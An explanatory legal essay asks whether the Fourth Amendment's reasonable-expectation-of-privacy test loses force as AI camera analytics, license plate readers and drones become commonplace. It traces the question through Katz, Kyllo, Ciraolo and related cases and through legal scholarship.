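# Do legal limits on AI surveillance weaken as the technology becomes commonplace?

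## What the law protects and what AI cameras can now do

The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution limits the power of police and other officials to search people and take their belongings. It covers only conduct that counts as a "search" or a "seizure". Since the Supreme Court decided *Katz v. United States* (1967), judges have mostly decided whether surveillance is a search by asking whether it intrudes on a "reasonable expectation of privacy", meaning one that the person holds and society accepts as reasonable. American police departments, shops and homeowners have installed cameras whose software can identify cars and people, follow them from street to street and help users draw conclusions about how they live. If constitutional protection depends on what people reasonably expect, does it shrink as such cameras become commonplace? Would any other legal test hold up better?

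### Why the word "search" matters

The Fourth Amendment, a single sentence ratified in 1791, bars unreasonable searches and seizures of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects", where "persons" means bodies and "effects" means belongings. It allows a warrant, a judge's written permission, only on "probable cause", which means a factual basis for thinking that evidence of a crime will turn up. The warrant must specifically describe the place to search and the people or things to seize.

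Courts recognise two kinds of search, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains. Officials conduct a search when they physically intrude on a protected area, such as a house, to get information. They also conduct one when they violate an expectation of privacy that society recognises as reasonable. This second rule, the expectation test, governs most surveillance from a distance. A search must be reasonable, which ordinarily means officers need a warrant.

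If the conduct is not a search, the Fourth Amendment does not require officers to have a warrant or any suspicion, and it does not limit how long they may watch someone. Other laws do little to limit AI cameras. In *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* (2025), Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, found no federal, state or local statute regulating the police command rooms where analysts use them. He also found no federal or state law on video analytics in general, although some places had rules for face recognition or plate readers. Police departments therefore largely write their own rules. In November 2026, an independent audit recommended that Seattle police obtain warrants before using the city's command room to track people, according to the news report *Audit Recommends New Guardrails for Seattle Police Surveillance Tools* (2026). If courts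 had already classed that tracking as a search, the police would ordinarily have been required to get warrants.

### The microphone on the phone booth

FBI agents suspected Charles Katz of phoning in bets from Los Angeles to Miami and Boston, a federal crime. Katz used a public telephone booth at about the same time each morning, so the agents attached a listening and recording device to the outside of the booth and ran it only while he was there. They made six recordings of his half of the conversations, averaging about three minutes each. The agents had no warrant, but the court of appeals upheld Katz's conviction because nobody had physically entered the booth.

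The government also pointed out that the booth was partly glass, so Katz was as visible inside it as on the pavement. Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the majority, replied that Katz had entered the booth to keep out "the uninvited ear", not to avoid being seen. A caller who shuts the door and pays the toll is "surely entitled to assume" that nobody is broadcasting the call to the world. Stewart accepted that the agents had acted with restraint and that a judge could properly have authorised what they did. But they had set the limits themselves, without a judge's prior approval, so the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. When surveillance counts as a search, a judge rather than the officer decides whether it can go ahead.

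The test that lawyers now quote comes not from Stewart's opinion but from Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurrence, a separate opinion by a justice who agrees with the result. Harlan set out two requirements. The person must "have exhibited an actual (subjective) expectation of privacy", and the expectation must be one that society is "prepared to recognize as 'reasonable'". His examples were a home, where people normally meet both requirements, and a conversation in the open, where any expectation of privacy would be unreasonable. A concurrence does not bind lower courts by itself, but later majorities adopted Harlan's wording and made it law.

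In a passage important for street cameras, Stewart wrote that what a person "knowingly exposes to the public" gets no protection, but what someone tries to keep private may be protected even in a place open to the public. Lower courts have relied on the first half to approve most police observation in public places. Ferguson argues that the Supreme Court's more recent decisions on long-term digital tracking support greater protection in public.

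Harlan's second requirement can be read descriptively, as concerning what people actually expect, or normatively, as concerning what they should be entitled to expect. If the FBI had announced in 1968 that it was putting a microphone on every phone booth in Los Angeles, and everyone had believed it, callers would have stopped expecting privacy. On the descriptive reading, the listening would then have stopped being a search. On the normative reading, the announcement would not have affected whether the listening was a search, because callers could still have been entitled to a private call.

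The opinions in *Katz* contain language supporting both a descriptive and a normative reading. Justice Byron White, in another concurrence, relied on what a reasonable person in the booth "would assume" about listeners, which sounds like a prediction about what people believe. Stewart wrote about what the caller was entitled to, citing the "vital role" that the public telephone had come to play in private communication, which is an argument about what society needs. Almost sixty years later, Ferguson still lists whether the test is "normative or empirical" among its unsettled questions. The answer matters here because the descriptive reading is the one open to the charge of circularity, that officials could reduce the protection simply by making surveillance familiar.

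### How video analytics works

Most footage from ordinary security cameras is never watched. *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (Stanley, 2019), a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), described a cost gap in which collecting video had become cheap but watching it remained expensive. Justice Department experts had found that most people's attention falls well below an acceptable level after only twenty minutes of watching monitors. So a person recorded by a dozen cameras on the way to work was still obscure in practice. Video analytics, software that turns footage into searchable data, closes that gap in several steps.

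The first capability is detection. A computer receives each frame as a grid of pixels, and even one minute of fairly low-resolution video contains about half a billion of them. Engineers train the software on large sets of labelled pictures until it can separate a car from the road behind it. In Ferguson's example of a dark door in a white wall, the contrast between dark and light pixels marks the edges, and the software labels edges in that arrangement "door". Gaps in the training pictures cause mistakes, so a system trained on bicycles but not motorcycles or scooters may confuse the three.

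Ferguson argues that video analytics differs legally from an officer's glance at a screen because each identification is an active search through data, matching a present image against stored ones. This description fits license plates and faces, which software compares with a database. It is less accurate for object detection, since a trained network keeps numerical settings derived from its training pictures and does not go back to the pictures themselves. His broader point still holds, because a system running analytics classifies and stores everything in view before any officer has a suspect or a question.

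Once the software detects a vehicle or a person, it tags the vehicle with its type and colour, or the person with clothing or a bag. In 2019, vendors already claimed that their products could record gender, race and age. License plate readers have also begun to record more than plates. *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* (Hively, 2026) reports that cameras from Flock Safety, a large American supplier, now log vehicle features and capture pedestrians as well as plates. Both police and private customers can search the results.

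The software can go from a description to a name if it has an image of a license plate or a face. It converts a plate into letters and numbers, which police can look up in a database of registered owners. It turns measurements of a face, such as the distances between eyes, nose and mouth, into a "faceprint", compares that with stored faceprints and returns a list of close matches. These matches are only candidates, and poor light, a bad angle or a grainy picture makes them less reliable. Police have made several false arrests based on face recognition.

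Software can also track a person it has not identified by matching a pedestrian on one camera with the same pedestrian on the next, which computer scientists call person re-identification. In 2019 Stanley described this as still hard for computers, because backgrounds, lighting and posture change between cameras and other objects block the view. Police were already getting results by combining software with human effort. In one Chicago case, detectives investigating a reported street attack identified the suspects by using public and private cameras to trace their earlier movements back to where they had come from.

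Analysts can then search the stored data in ordinary words, without starting from a plate number. Flock advertises a search for a "white F-150 with a ladder in the back", which the Congressional Research Service quotes as an example of what police customers can now type.

The last step is inference, deriving facts that no camera recorded. A plate reader might record a car passing the same corner at 7:50 on four Sunday mornings. Someone could infer that the driver belongs to the church on that corner, but that may be wrong. Ferguson notes that location alone often reveals identity, since anyone who knows where a person sleeps can usually work out who the person is. *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, describes police systems that go further, combining material such as vehicle registrations and social media posts into a picture of someone's habits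 and connections, including those of people who have broken no law.

### What vision-language models added

Until recently, each of these steps worked only for categories that engineers had chosen in advance. A model trained on millions of photographs of horses and elephants could find only those animals. *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (Stanley, 2025) explains that vision-language models combine image recognition with the kind of model behind chatbots, which lets them apply general knowledge from text to pictures. Such a model might find a zebra without having seen a photograph of one, because it has the information that a zebra looks like a horse with stripes. Users can also write instructions that no engineer foresaw. Stanley's examples include a text message when the dog jumps on the couch and an alert when a Black man enters the neighbourhood. The models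 will also produce assessments of a person's emotional state or social class.

The cost of analysing video fell at the same time. Stanley put it at roughly ten cents an hour for a general model in early 2025. Chicago's network of more than 32,000 linked cameras produces at least 768,000 hours of video a day. At that price, software could analyse all of it for about $77,000 a day, or $28 million a year. People watching one screen each would need to work 96,000 eight-hour shifts a day to do the same.

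The models of that period made many mistakes. Stanley describes a trade-press test of one security product that produced some results that were "incredibly impressive" and others that were "incredibly bad", and researchers reported that most models had trouble with counting and with the position of objects. Ferguson describes an experiment in which researchers showed doorbell-camera videos to three models from 2023 and 2024 and asked whether a crime was taking place and whether to call the police. The models disagreed about the same footage. The experiment suggests that a city's choice of software can affect whom police investigate. It is weaker evidence of how often current systems err, because those models are now several generations old.

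### Who has these systems

Ferguson describes real-time crime centers as command rooms where police receive live camera feeds, plate-reader data, gunshot-detector alerts and emergency calls. Officers there use video analytics in three ways. They patrol virtually by moving from camera to camera. They search stored footage after a crime and can follow a suspect back through the hours before it, a capability Ferguson compares to a time machine. They also set automatic alerts for unusual events, such as movement in an empty park at two in the morning, though as of 2025 few departments used alerts more complex than that.

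These rooms have multiplied. Biometric Update's *US biometric surveillance database reaches 10000 data points* counted about 100 in November 2022; by October 2026, hundreds of departments had one, according to NPR's *Flock is catching flak*. Just over 100 agencies used Fusus, a leading software package for such centers, in 2024. Its owner, the police-equipment company Axon, says the number has since more than doubled. The figures come partly from the *Atlas of Surveillance*, a database that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, runs with the University of Nevada, Reno. In August 2026 it held more than 15,000 entries on police technology from over 6,000 jurisdictions. Some of the rise must reflect volunteers finding systems that already existed, but that would not explain the growth Axon reports in its own customers.

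Officers who use the software value the time it saves. A sheriff's lieutenant in South Carolina told NPR that combining city footage with plate data had helped his department find a man who shot a police officer. A police official in Maryland gave the usual reassurance that officers look only at people who are committing crimes. That may well be true of the officers, but the software has to process everyone who passes to find the few people they want.

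Plate readers have spread furthest. A 2020 federal survey found them in every police department serving more than a million residents and in nearly 90 per cent of sheriffs' offices with 500 or more deputies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024). Smaller agencies have been catching up, many of them with cameras from Flock. *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, put the number of Flock cameras in the country at more than 100,000 in November 2026. Many of Flock's customers are private. *Understanding ICE Surveillance* (2026), from the University of Michigan's public-policy programme STPP, lists malls, grocery stores, hospitals, schools and churches alongside police departments among the buyers of nearly 80,000 cameras. The two totals may count different things, so the gap between them is weak evidence of growth.

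For businesses more generally, Stanley reported in 2025 that most commercial surveillance cameras came with some form of built-in analytics. Criminal Legal News' *Electronic Freedom Foundation's Atlas Surveillance Helps You Watch Those Who Watch Us* put the number of cameras on American homes at about 10 million in February 2023, but did not separate those with analytics from those that only record. By then police had about 2,000 known partnerships with Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, and its Neighbors app. Businesses can also opt to connect their own cameras to a police center, where software can analyse the footage even if the cameras have no analytics of their own.

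## The argument that the protection undermines itself

The worry that the spread of AI cameras could shrink the Fourth Amendment, without any judge or legislator choosing that result, comes down to a short argument:

1. Courts protect people from a kind of surveillance only if people reasonably expect to be free of it.
2. People's expectations follow the practices they see around them.
3. The spread of a surveillance technology changes those practices.
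4. Therefore the spread of a surveillance technology lowers the legal protection against it.

Premise 1 is a legal claim that court decisions can confirm or refute. Premises 2 and 3 are empirical, and surveys and experiments can test premise 2. Premise 3 is safe enough for cameras, since more cameras mean more watching, but technology can also leave people with more privacy. *Has Technology Killed the Fourth Amendment?* (2012), a lecture by the federal appeals judge Alex Kozinski, written up with his former clerk Eric Nguyen, gives several examples. Shops once kept carbon copies of credit cards, which a thief could take from the bin. In 1989, someone listened in on a mobile phone call between Prince Charles and Camilla Parker Bowles. Encryption has since prevented both kinds of snooping, and people came to expect more privacy as a result.

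The argument also depends on judges knowing what people expect, which they rarely measure. Jim Harper, in *Administering the Fourth Amendment in the Digital Age*, objects that judges use their own views as a stand-in for society's, though they are "neither public opinion researchers nor sociologists". Kozinski and Nguyen point out that if ten people in a hundred are exhibitionists and ninety guard their privacy, an observer notices the ten. Protection could therefore fall because judges believe that expectations have fallen, even if most people's have not changed.

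### From a television broadcast to the marketplace

The objection is nearly as old as the test. In his lectures *Perspectives on the Fourth Amendment* (1974), the law professor Anthony Amsterdam criticized Harlan's requirement that a person actually expect privacy. He pointed out that the government could eliminate everyone's expectation by announcing on television every half hour that the whole country was now under electronic surveillance. He concluded that actual expectations should not be part of the test, and that judges should instead ask how much privacy a free society would have left if police could use the technique without constitutional limits.

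Richard Posner, then a law professor and later a federal judge, raised a different objection in 1979. He called it circular to make privacy depend on reasonable expectations, because what people expect depends on the legal rule. If judges require a warrant for face recognition, people will come to expect anonymity in a crowd and the ruling will look correct, but so would a ruling that required no warrant, because people would then expect to be identified. This circularity makes the test a poor guide, but it does not by itself predict that protection will decline. A decline also requires something outside the courts to lower expectations, as the government does in Amsterdam's example.

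The Supreme Court answered a version of Amsterdam's example the same year, in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Police had asked a telephone company, without a warrant, to record the numbers that a robbery suspect dialled from home. Justice Harry Blackmun's majority opinion held that this was not a search. In its fifth footnote, Blackmun imagined the government announcing on national television that officers would now enter any home without a warrant, after which people might stop expecting privacy at home. He also imagined a refugee from a totalitarian country who wrongly assumed that the police were listening to every call. He wrote that when influences "alien to well-recognized Fourth Amendment freedoms" had conditioned a person's expectations, those expectations could not decide the case, and judges should make a normative inquiry.

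Footnote 5 is the nearest thing to an official reply to the circularity argument, but it is narrower than it seems, and the Court did not need it to decide the case. Blackmun's examples involve a hostile government and a freedom that everyone already recognises, such as privacy at home. A neighbour's doorbell camera is hardly an alien influence, and no court has long recognised a right to walk down a street unidentified. In the main text, Blackmun also relied on the kind of everyday conditioning that the footnote leaves out. He wrote, "We doubt that people in general entertain any actual expectation of privacy" in dialled numbers, partly because customers see their long-distance calls listed on the monthly bill. On this reasoning, a routine business practice such as itemised billing could remove the protection, even though a government broadcast could not.

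Justice Antonin Scalia acknowledged the problem in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), a case about police who pointed a heat-sensing camera at a house. Citing Posner, he wrote that critics had often called the expectation test circular, "and hence subjective and unpredictable". He kept the test but held that the interior of a home had a minimum of protection that police technology could not reduce.

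Justice Samuel Alito went further in *United States v. Jones* (2012). Federal agents had tracked a suspect's car for 28 days with an attached GPS device. The majority decided the case on the physical intrusion. Alito, writing for four justices, preferred the expectation test but admitted that it assumes people have stable expectations. He wrote that dramatic technological change may put popular expectations "in flux" and eventually change attitudes. Some people may think the convenience is worth the loss of privacy, and others may accept the loss as inevitable. Alito's account fits the spread of AI cameras better than a sinister broadcast does, because nobody in it sets out to manipulate the public.

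Alito still concluded that the long tracking was a search, because society had expected that the police would not record a car's every movement for weeks and had assumed that in the main they "simply could not" do so. That was a fair statement about 2012, but it may be false in a town with license plate readers at every junction. The opinion therefore supports both sides. Alito took the circularity argument seriously and found protection anyway, but his reason could stop being true as the technology spreads.

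He also allowed that public concern might lead legislatures to act. Judges have sometimes preferred to wait. In 2010, Justice Anthony Kennedy warned against ruling too broadly on a new technology before its role in society was clear. *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, criticises this habit, arguing that courts that wait for norms to settle give up their power to shape them. If premise 2 is true, the delay favours whoever installs the cameras.

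### Three ways a technology becomes commonplace

The spread of a technology can mean that consumers own a device, that people depend on a service that generates data about them, or that police use a tool widely. The circularity argument treats these alike, although courts distinguish between them.

Consumer ownership has the most direct legal effect. In *Kyllo*, Scalia made the protection of the home conditional on the device not being in general public use. If millions of people buy a device, police may be able to argue that using it on a house is no longer a search. The condition comes close to writing premises 1 to 3 into the law, but only for homes and devices that extend the senses.

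Dependence on a service affects legal protection through the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose protection for information that they voluntarily give to a business. The service's popularity is formally irrelevant, since a bank's only customer loses as much protection as one of a hundred million. Near-universal use may even help the person under surveillance, who can argue that nobody voluntarily gives data to a service they cannot do without. Stewart's reliance in *Katz* on the importance of the public telephone supports that argument. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court extended protection to the location records that mobile phone companies keep on their customers.

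Police deployment should have no effect if judges apply the principle in footnote 5, but Matthew Tokson's *Knowledge and Fourth Amendment Privacy* (2016) collects cases in which the government's own practices reduced people's protection. In *California v. Carney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that drivers have a lower expectation of privacy in their vehicles because they know how heavily the state regulates cars and how often police stop them. That helped justify letting officers search a vehicle without a warrant, though they still need probable cause. Similar reasoning lets officials inspect gun dealers, mines and junkyards without a warrant, because the owners went into business knowing about the inspections. Tokson concludes that it remains unclear whether government surveillance can lower expectations of privacy. His cases mostly involve regulation with a purpose other than catching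 criminals, so toll or traffic cameras seem more likely to weaken protection than a program the police announce as surveillance.

A single product can spread in all three ways. Kozinski and Nguyen call the result a "vicious cycle". A company sells a popular product and uses it to collect data on its customers. The government asks for the data, or starts using the technology itself, without most people knowing. When a defendant objects in court, prosecutors reply that the technology is in general public use and that the defendant had already shared the information with someone else. Doorbell cameras fit this pattern well, since homeowners buy them, the manufacturer stores the video, and police ask for it.

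Their test case is weaker. They imagine the Court deciding *Katz* today, when people shout into mobile phones at airports, and guess that it would find phone calls no longer private. But Katz won because he had shut the phone booth door to keep others from listening, which a person shouting in an airport has not done. Police still need a warrant to tap a phone, even after decades of loud public phone calls.

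### Which reading of the test is vulnerable

Premise 1 assumes that judges apply one test. Orin Kerr, in *Four Models of Fourth Amendment Protection* (2007), argues that the Supreme Court applies four models under a single name, often switching between them within an opinion. If police use linked cameras to follow a named pedestrian around a city for a month without a warrant, the effect of more cameras on the pedestrian's legal protection depends on which model the judge picks.

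Under the probabilistic model, the less likely it was that other people or the police would learn the information, the more reasonable it was to expect privacy. In *Bond v. United States* (2000), an officer had squeezed a bus passenger's soft bag in the overhead rack. The majority found a search because passengers do not expect people to feel their luggage for its contents. Two dissenting justices thought there was no privacy to invade because every traveller knows that strangers push bags about. Both sides relied on what happens on buses, so a change in how people behave there could have changed the answer. The probabilistic model fits premise 1, and under it each new camera weakens the pedestrian's case. Kerr's later wording makes the danger plainer. In *The Government's Brief in United States v. Jones* (2011), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he writes that the reasonableness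 of an expectation depends on how common or expected the government's conduct appears to be.

A judge using the private facts model considers how personal the information is, regardless of how officials obtained it. A record of someone's movements over a month can reveal visits to a clinic, a mosque or a lover, whether the city has fifty cameras or fifty thousand. Customs about what is personal can change, but buying more cameras is not enough to change them.

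Under the positive law model, an expectation of privacy is reasonable when another law, such as trespass law, supports it. The spread of a surveillance technology matters only if it leads to a change in that law. Under the policy model, judges decide directly whether the Fourth Amendment should regulate the practice. Wide deployment can then count in favour of protection, because unregulated use would affect more people.

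Kerr argues that the Court should not choose one model, because police work is too varied for a single measure and different models suit different settings. That defence weakens the circularity argument, since nothing obliges a court to reduce protection when people expect less privacy. But it also leaves prosecutors free to invoke the probabilistic model. In a later article, *Emerging Principles of Fourth Amendment Privacy* (2020), Tokson notes that the Court has ruled both ways on whether the likelihood of detection determines the Amendment's scope.

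Scholars dispute how often judges really reason from likelihood. Tokson found in 2016 that courts applying *Katz* typically inquire into people's actual expectations. At about the same time, Donald Dripps concluded in *Perspectives on the Fourth Amendment Forty Years Later* that the law had substantially, though not completely, adopted the normative approach that Amsterdam defended. Tokson and Dripps may be looking at different things, because a judge can write about what people expect but decide based on what they deserve. Tokson concedes that this can be neither proved nor ruled out.

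Kerr himself has moved towards a reading of the *Katz* test under which protection would barely weaken as a technology becomes common. *Katz as Originalism* (2022) argues that the test is best understood as a way to identify modern equivalents of the physical entries that counted as searches in 1791. Whether a listening device is equivalent to breaking into a room does not depend on how many devices the police own. But this reading gives little help to someone on a public street, where there is no private space to enter. The spread of surveillance would be a reason to protect people there only under a theory such as the one in Kerr (2011), *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, which holds that courts raise protection when technology expands police power.

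### What happens when people know

Tokson's main argument is about how premise 2 gets into court decisions. Expectations are hard to observe, so judges look at knowledge instead. If a marching band passes a house every Sunday at ten, someone who knows this and sunbathes in the front garden at that hour cannot expect privacy. Judges usually attribute to the defendant what people in general know. In *United States v. Forrester* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect the addresses on a suspect's emails. It reasoned that internet users "should know" that their providers handle this information, and did not ask whether the suspect knew.

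If protection depends on people's ignorance, it will shrink as they learn more, which Tokson expects them to do. Young people know more about technology than their elders, and the share of American adults with a college degree rose from 4.6 per cent in 1940 to 32 per cent in 2015. News can also speed up this learning unpredictably. *USA Today* reported in 2006 that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records, but few people paid attention. After Edward Snowden leaked the agency's documents in 2013, the subject was widely discussed, and by 2015, 87 per cent of Americans had heard at least a little about government surveillance of phones and the internet. Tokson argues that it would be strange for a constitutional right to depend on which stories make the news.

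On this account, campaigners have to tell the public about surveillance to win laws against it, but if they fail, they have helped to destroy the expectation of privacy that protected people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Atlas of Surveillance* would count as evidence for the police that people no longer expect privacy. So would a city's decision to post a sign under every camera, while a department that kept its surveillance secret would help preserve its residents' constitutional protection.

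The reasoning is sound for any judge who ties protection to knowledge, but the forecast is less certain. Degrees and familiarity with gadgets are poor measures of what people know about police methods, and Tokson's own survey found that mobile phone users knew very little about location tracking, despite the many criminal cases that had involved it. He accepts that new tools open new gaps in knowledge, though he expects these to close faster. *Carpenter* also went against the trend two years after he wrote, when the Court protected those same location records even though anyone who had followed the litigation knew about the practice.

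### Many small intrusions

*Privacy Nicks* (Woodrow Hartzog, Evan Selinger and Johanna Gunawan, 2024) describes how the protection might wear down without any dramatic event. A "nick" is a use of technology that exposes people a little more but carries little immediate risk of harm, such as a grocery store using face recognition to identify shoppers. A "chop" creates a serious and immediate risk, as when someone uses a face-search website to stalk a stranger. Lawmakers sometimes respond to chops but almost always ignore nicks. As people get used to nicks, the next chop meets less resistance and sets a new baseline, from which further nicks begin. *Privacy Nicks* argues that because judges set the legal threshold by what people expect, the law ends up permitting whatever people can learn to tolerate.

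Only part of this erosion depends on the circularity of the expectation test. If the Supreme Court replaced the test with a fixed list of forbidden techniques, small intrusions, or nicks, would still accumulate outside the list. Hartzog and colleagues give three reasons that have nothing to do with expectations. Privacy law generally requires a definite harm, and a nick causes little. Consent is very easy to establish, because people click "agree". The law also deals with one actor's direct effect on one person, so nobody is responsible for the combined effect of a thousand cameras with a thousand owners.

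Protection can also weaken as surveillance becomes easier, even if people's expectations of privacy don't change. Hartzog and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Harry Surden, who observed that physical and technical limits have often protected privacy where the law did not. Nobody passed a law against recognising every face in a crowd, because nobody could do it. When software makes it easy, people lose that protection at once.

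Political resignation is a third route, and it does depend on premise 2. Voters who have stopped noticing cameras will not press their representatives to restrict them, and the representatives live among the same cameras. This could happen under any constitutional test. Premise 1 matters only to the claim that judges will lower the threshold for a search as people adapt. If judges took a firmly normative view, that claim would fail, but the rest of the argument would stand.

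Their case rests mainly on psychological research, which is suggestive. They cite experiments by Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe in which people judged something more normal when they learned that it was more frequent, along with older findings that mere exposure makes people like things more. None of these studies followed people living under growing surveillance. They acknowledge that it is uncertain whether people adapt in this way, how widespread such adaptation is and whether it carries over from one setting to another. They argue that lawmakers should not wait for the ideal studies, which would track people for years, because the change might be hard to reverse by the time the results arrive.

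Some of their examples have turned out ambiguous. They worried that pandemic tracking apps would become permanent, citing a warning about Canada's, but Canada retired its app in 2022. They also expected license plate readers to go from controversy to indifference, as security cameras had. The readers have spread, but the Seattle auditors' call for warrants before camera tracking shows that not everyone is indifferent.

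## When a device is in general public use

In one line of cases, the Supreme Court has openly allowed a technology's popularity to reduce people's protection from it. The first cases involved police looking down from aircraft, and they led to one in which police used a heat-sensing camera outside a house in Oregon.

### Looking down from the air

In September 1982, an anonymous caller told police in Santa Clara, California, that marijuana was growing in a backyard. A ten-foot fence blocked the view from the street, so two officers trained to recognise marijuana flew over the house in a private plane at 1,000 feet. They saw plants eight to ten feet tall and photographed the area with an ordinary 35mm camera. They used that evidence to get a warrant and seized 73 plants.

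The yard was part of the home's "curtilage", the land immediately around a house, which courts generally protect like the house itself. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the Supreme Court still held, five to four, that the flight was not a search. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that anyone flying through that airspace who glanced down could have seen the same plants. He concluded that, because private and commercial flights were "routine", the grower could not reasonably expect privacy from observation at that height.

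In his dissent, reprinted on FindLaw, Justice Lewis Powell objected that air travellers get at most a fleeting, anonymous glimpse of the ground. He noted that many people fence their yards but few build roofs over them. Flights to study one particular garden were uncommon over Santa Clara, even if planes in general were common. Burger did not see why a grower's expectations should depend on a plane's purpose if the altitude was the same. The justices disagreed about whether a court should count how often the technology is present or how often people use it the way the police did.

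On the same day, the Court decided *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), in which federal environmental officials had photographed a chemical plant with a precise aerial mapping camera. The majority found that this was not a search, and stressed that the plant was not next to a private home. It also warned that using equipment "not generally available to the public", such as satellite technology, might require a warrant. Satellite images are now on the internet, and in the Alaska Supreme Court case *State of Alaska v. John William McKelvey III* (2024), the state's lawyers cited them as a reason police had not needed a warrant to photograph a man's greenhouse.

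In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), the Court allowed police to look into a partly open greenhouse from a helicopter only 400 feet up. Four justices thought *Ciraolo* settled the matter, because any member of the public could lawfully have flown there. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who supplied the fifth vote, thought the legality of the flight proved little about what people could expect, because helicopters can lawfully fly at almost any height. She asked instead whether the public travelled at that height "with sufficient regularity" to make an expectation of privacy unreasonable. Riley lost because he had offered no evidence that such flights were rare.

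O'Connor's test is a version of Kerr's probabilistic model that puts the burden of proof on the person under surveillance. A defendant challenging the use of a police drone under it would need evidence of how often other people's drones pass over at the same height, which few defendants could easily collect.

State judges applied similar reasoning to lenses. According to the Alaska Supreme Court, South Dakota's highest court in 1988 allowed police to use a telephoto lens from the air to photograph marijuana plants inside a home, partly because nobody had shown that the equipment was unusual. Two years later, a Wisconsin court allowed police to view a yard from the air with binoculars and "generally available" zoom lenses, provided that flights over the area were not rare.

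### A thermal camera outside a house

At 3:20 one morning in January 1992, two agents pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's home in Florence, Oregon, from a car across the street. The device converts invisible infrared radiation into a picture in which hot areas are white and cool ones black. Growing marijuana indoors typically requires powerful lamps, and the picture showed that the garage roof and a side wall were hotter than the rest of the house. A judge relied on the scan, informants' tips and utility bills to issue a warrant, and agents found more than 100 plants.

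The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), held by five votes to four that the scan was a search, although Canada's Supreme Court later reached the opposite result on thermal imaging. Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented, divided Scalia's rule into four elements. Officials conduct a search when:

1. they use technology that enhances the senses;
2. they obtain any information about the interior of a home;
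3. they could not otherwise have obtained it without physically intruding on a protected area; and
4. the technology is not in general public use, or "at least" in that situation.

The government argued that the imager had only measured heat on the outside walls. Scalia replied that a powerful microphone likewise picks up only the sound that leaves a house, and a satellite only the light. He wrote that accepting this argument would leave homeowners "at the mercy of advancing technology", and noted that the Justice Department was already funding radar meant to detect people through walls.

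Scalia also refused to limit the rule to intimate details. Even a crude imager might reveal when someone takes a nightly bath, while a sophisticated one might reveal only that a closet light was on. Officers could not know in advance whether a scan would pick up intimate details, so under a rule based on intimacy they would not know when they needed a warrant.

In *Kyllo*, Stevens argued that the agents had merely noticed warm walls and deduced what was inside, and that a deduction cannot be a search. Scalia answered that the search was the measurement, which the agents had to make before deducing anything. But he added that if Stevens meant only that an inference is not a search, "we certainly agree". *Kyllo* therefore protects people against the collection of new data from inside a home, but offers little protection when software draws conclusions from footage that the police already hold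 lawfully.

### How common is common enough?

Scalia's opinion states the fourth element inconsistently. His words "at least where" suggest that the Court was ruling only on uncommon devices and leaving common ones undecided. When he restated the rule at the end of the opinion, he dropped "at least", which makes rarity look like part of the definition of a search. In a footnote between the two passages, he wrote that general public use "may be a factor" and attributed that factor to *Ciraolo*. He added that the Court did not need to reexamine it because thermal imaging was clearly not "routine".

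None of these passages states that police may point a common device at a home without a warrant, so lawyers have to infer it. The inference is reasonable, since the condition would otherwise have no effect and *Ciraolo* had already allowed police to observe a yard from a plane without a warrant. But a court could reject it without overruling *Kyllo*.

The condition is also hard to reconcile with Scalia's stated aim of preserving the degree of privacy from government that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. In 1791, officials could not learn how warm a room was without going in, and the number of people who have since bought thermal cameras does not change that baseline.

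Stevens objected that Scalia had not said how much use was enough, and that the imager was not rare. Its maker had produced nearly a thousand of that model and 4,000 to 5,000 of its predecessor, and there were another 5,000 to 6,000 units of a competing product. Anyone could rent one from half a dozen national companies by calling a toll-free number. Stevens also called the condition "somewhat perverse" because the threat to privacy was likely to grow as intrusive equipment became easier to get.

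Stevens's objection is the circularity argument applied to a single device. He would have required a warrant only when technology gave officers "the functional equivalent of actual presence" in the home. A device's popularity is irrelevant to that test, so protection would not shrink as sales grew. But the test would have allowed the agents to scan Kyllo's house, since Stevens thought the imager revealed only heat that had already left the building.

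Anyone could rent the imager in *Kyllo*, yet the majority found that it was not in general public use, so being on the market cannot be enough to meet that condition. Judges sometimes overlook this. Even the Alaska Supreme Court, in an opinion critical of the condition, described the imager as not commercially available.

Thermal cameras have since become consumer goods. In 2014, FLIR began selling one that attached to an iPhone for about $350, and Seek Thermal released a phone attachment for about $200. If general public use means that ordinary people can readily buy and operate a device, police could argue that the scan of Kyllo's house would no longer be a search. If it means that people routinely do what the agents did, the argument is much weaker, because owners presumably use these cameras mostly to look for draughts and faulty wiring in their own homes, and seldom to scan a neighbour's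 house. The phrase could mean either, and Scalia's reliance on *Ciraolo* does not settle which is right, since the majority there relied on how common flights were and ignored what passengers were looking at.

### Drones in Michigan

In 2008, Long Lake Township in northern Michigan settled a zoning dispute with Todd Maxon over salvaged vehicles on his land. Neighbours later complained that the junk was piling up. Buildings and trees hid most of the property from the ground, so the township hired a drone operator, who photographed it three times in 2017 and 2018. The township then sued, and Todd and Heather Maxon asked the court to exclude the photographs.

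The Michigan Court of Appeals ruled two to one for the Maxons in *Long Lake Township v Todd Maxon and Heather Maxon* (2021). Judge Kathleen Jansen wrote that the availability of new technology does not by itself determine which expectations are reasonable. She distinguished drones from planes and helicopters because drones fly lower, are easier to deploy and usually have a particular target. She added that people may generally expect others to obey the law. Federal rules barred operators from flying drones over people, and a low flight over private land might be a trespass.

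Parts of this reasoning would still weaken as drones spread. Jansen relied on drone flights being less commonplace than plane flights, and on people regarding a low flight over their property as exceptional. Regular drone deliveries to the neighbours could make both assumptions false. She also cited a Michigan statute that forbids using a drone to take pictures that invade a "reasonable expectation of privacy". The statute does not provide an independent standard, because it uses the same phrase the court was trying to apply.

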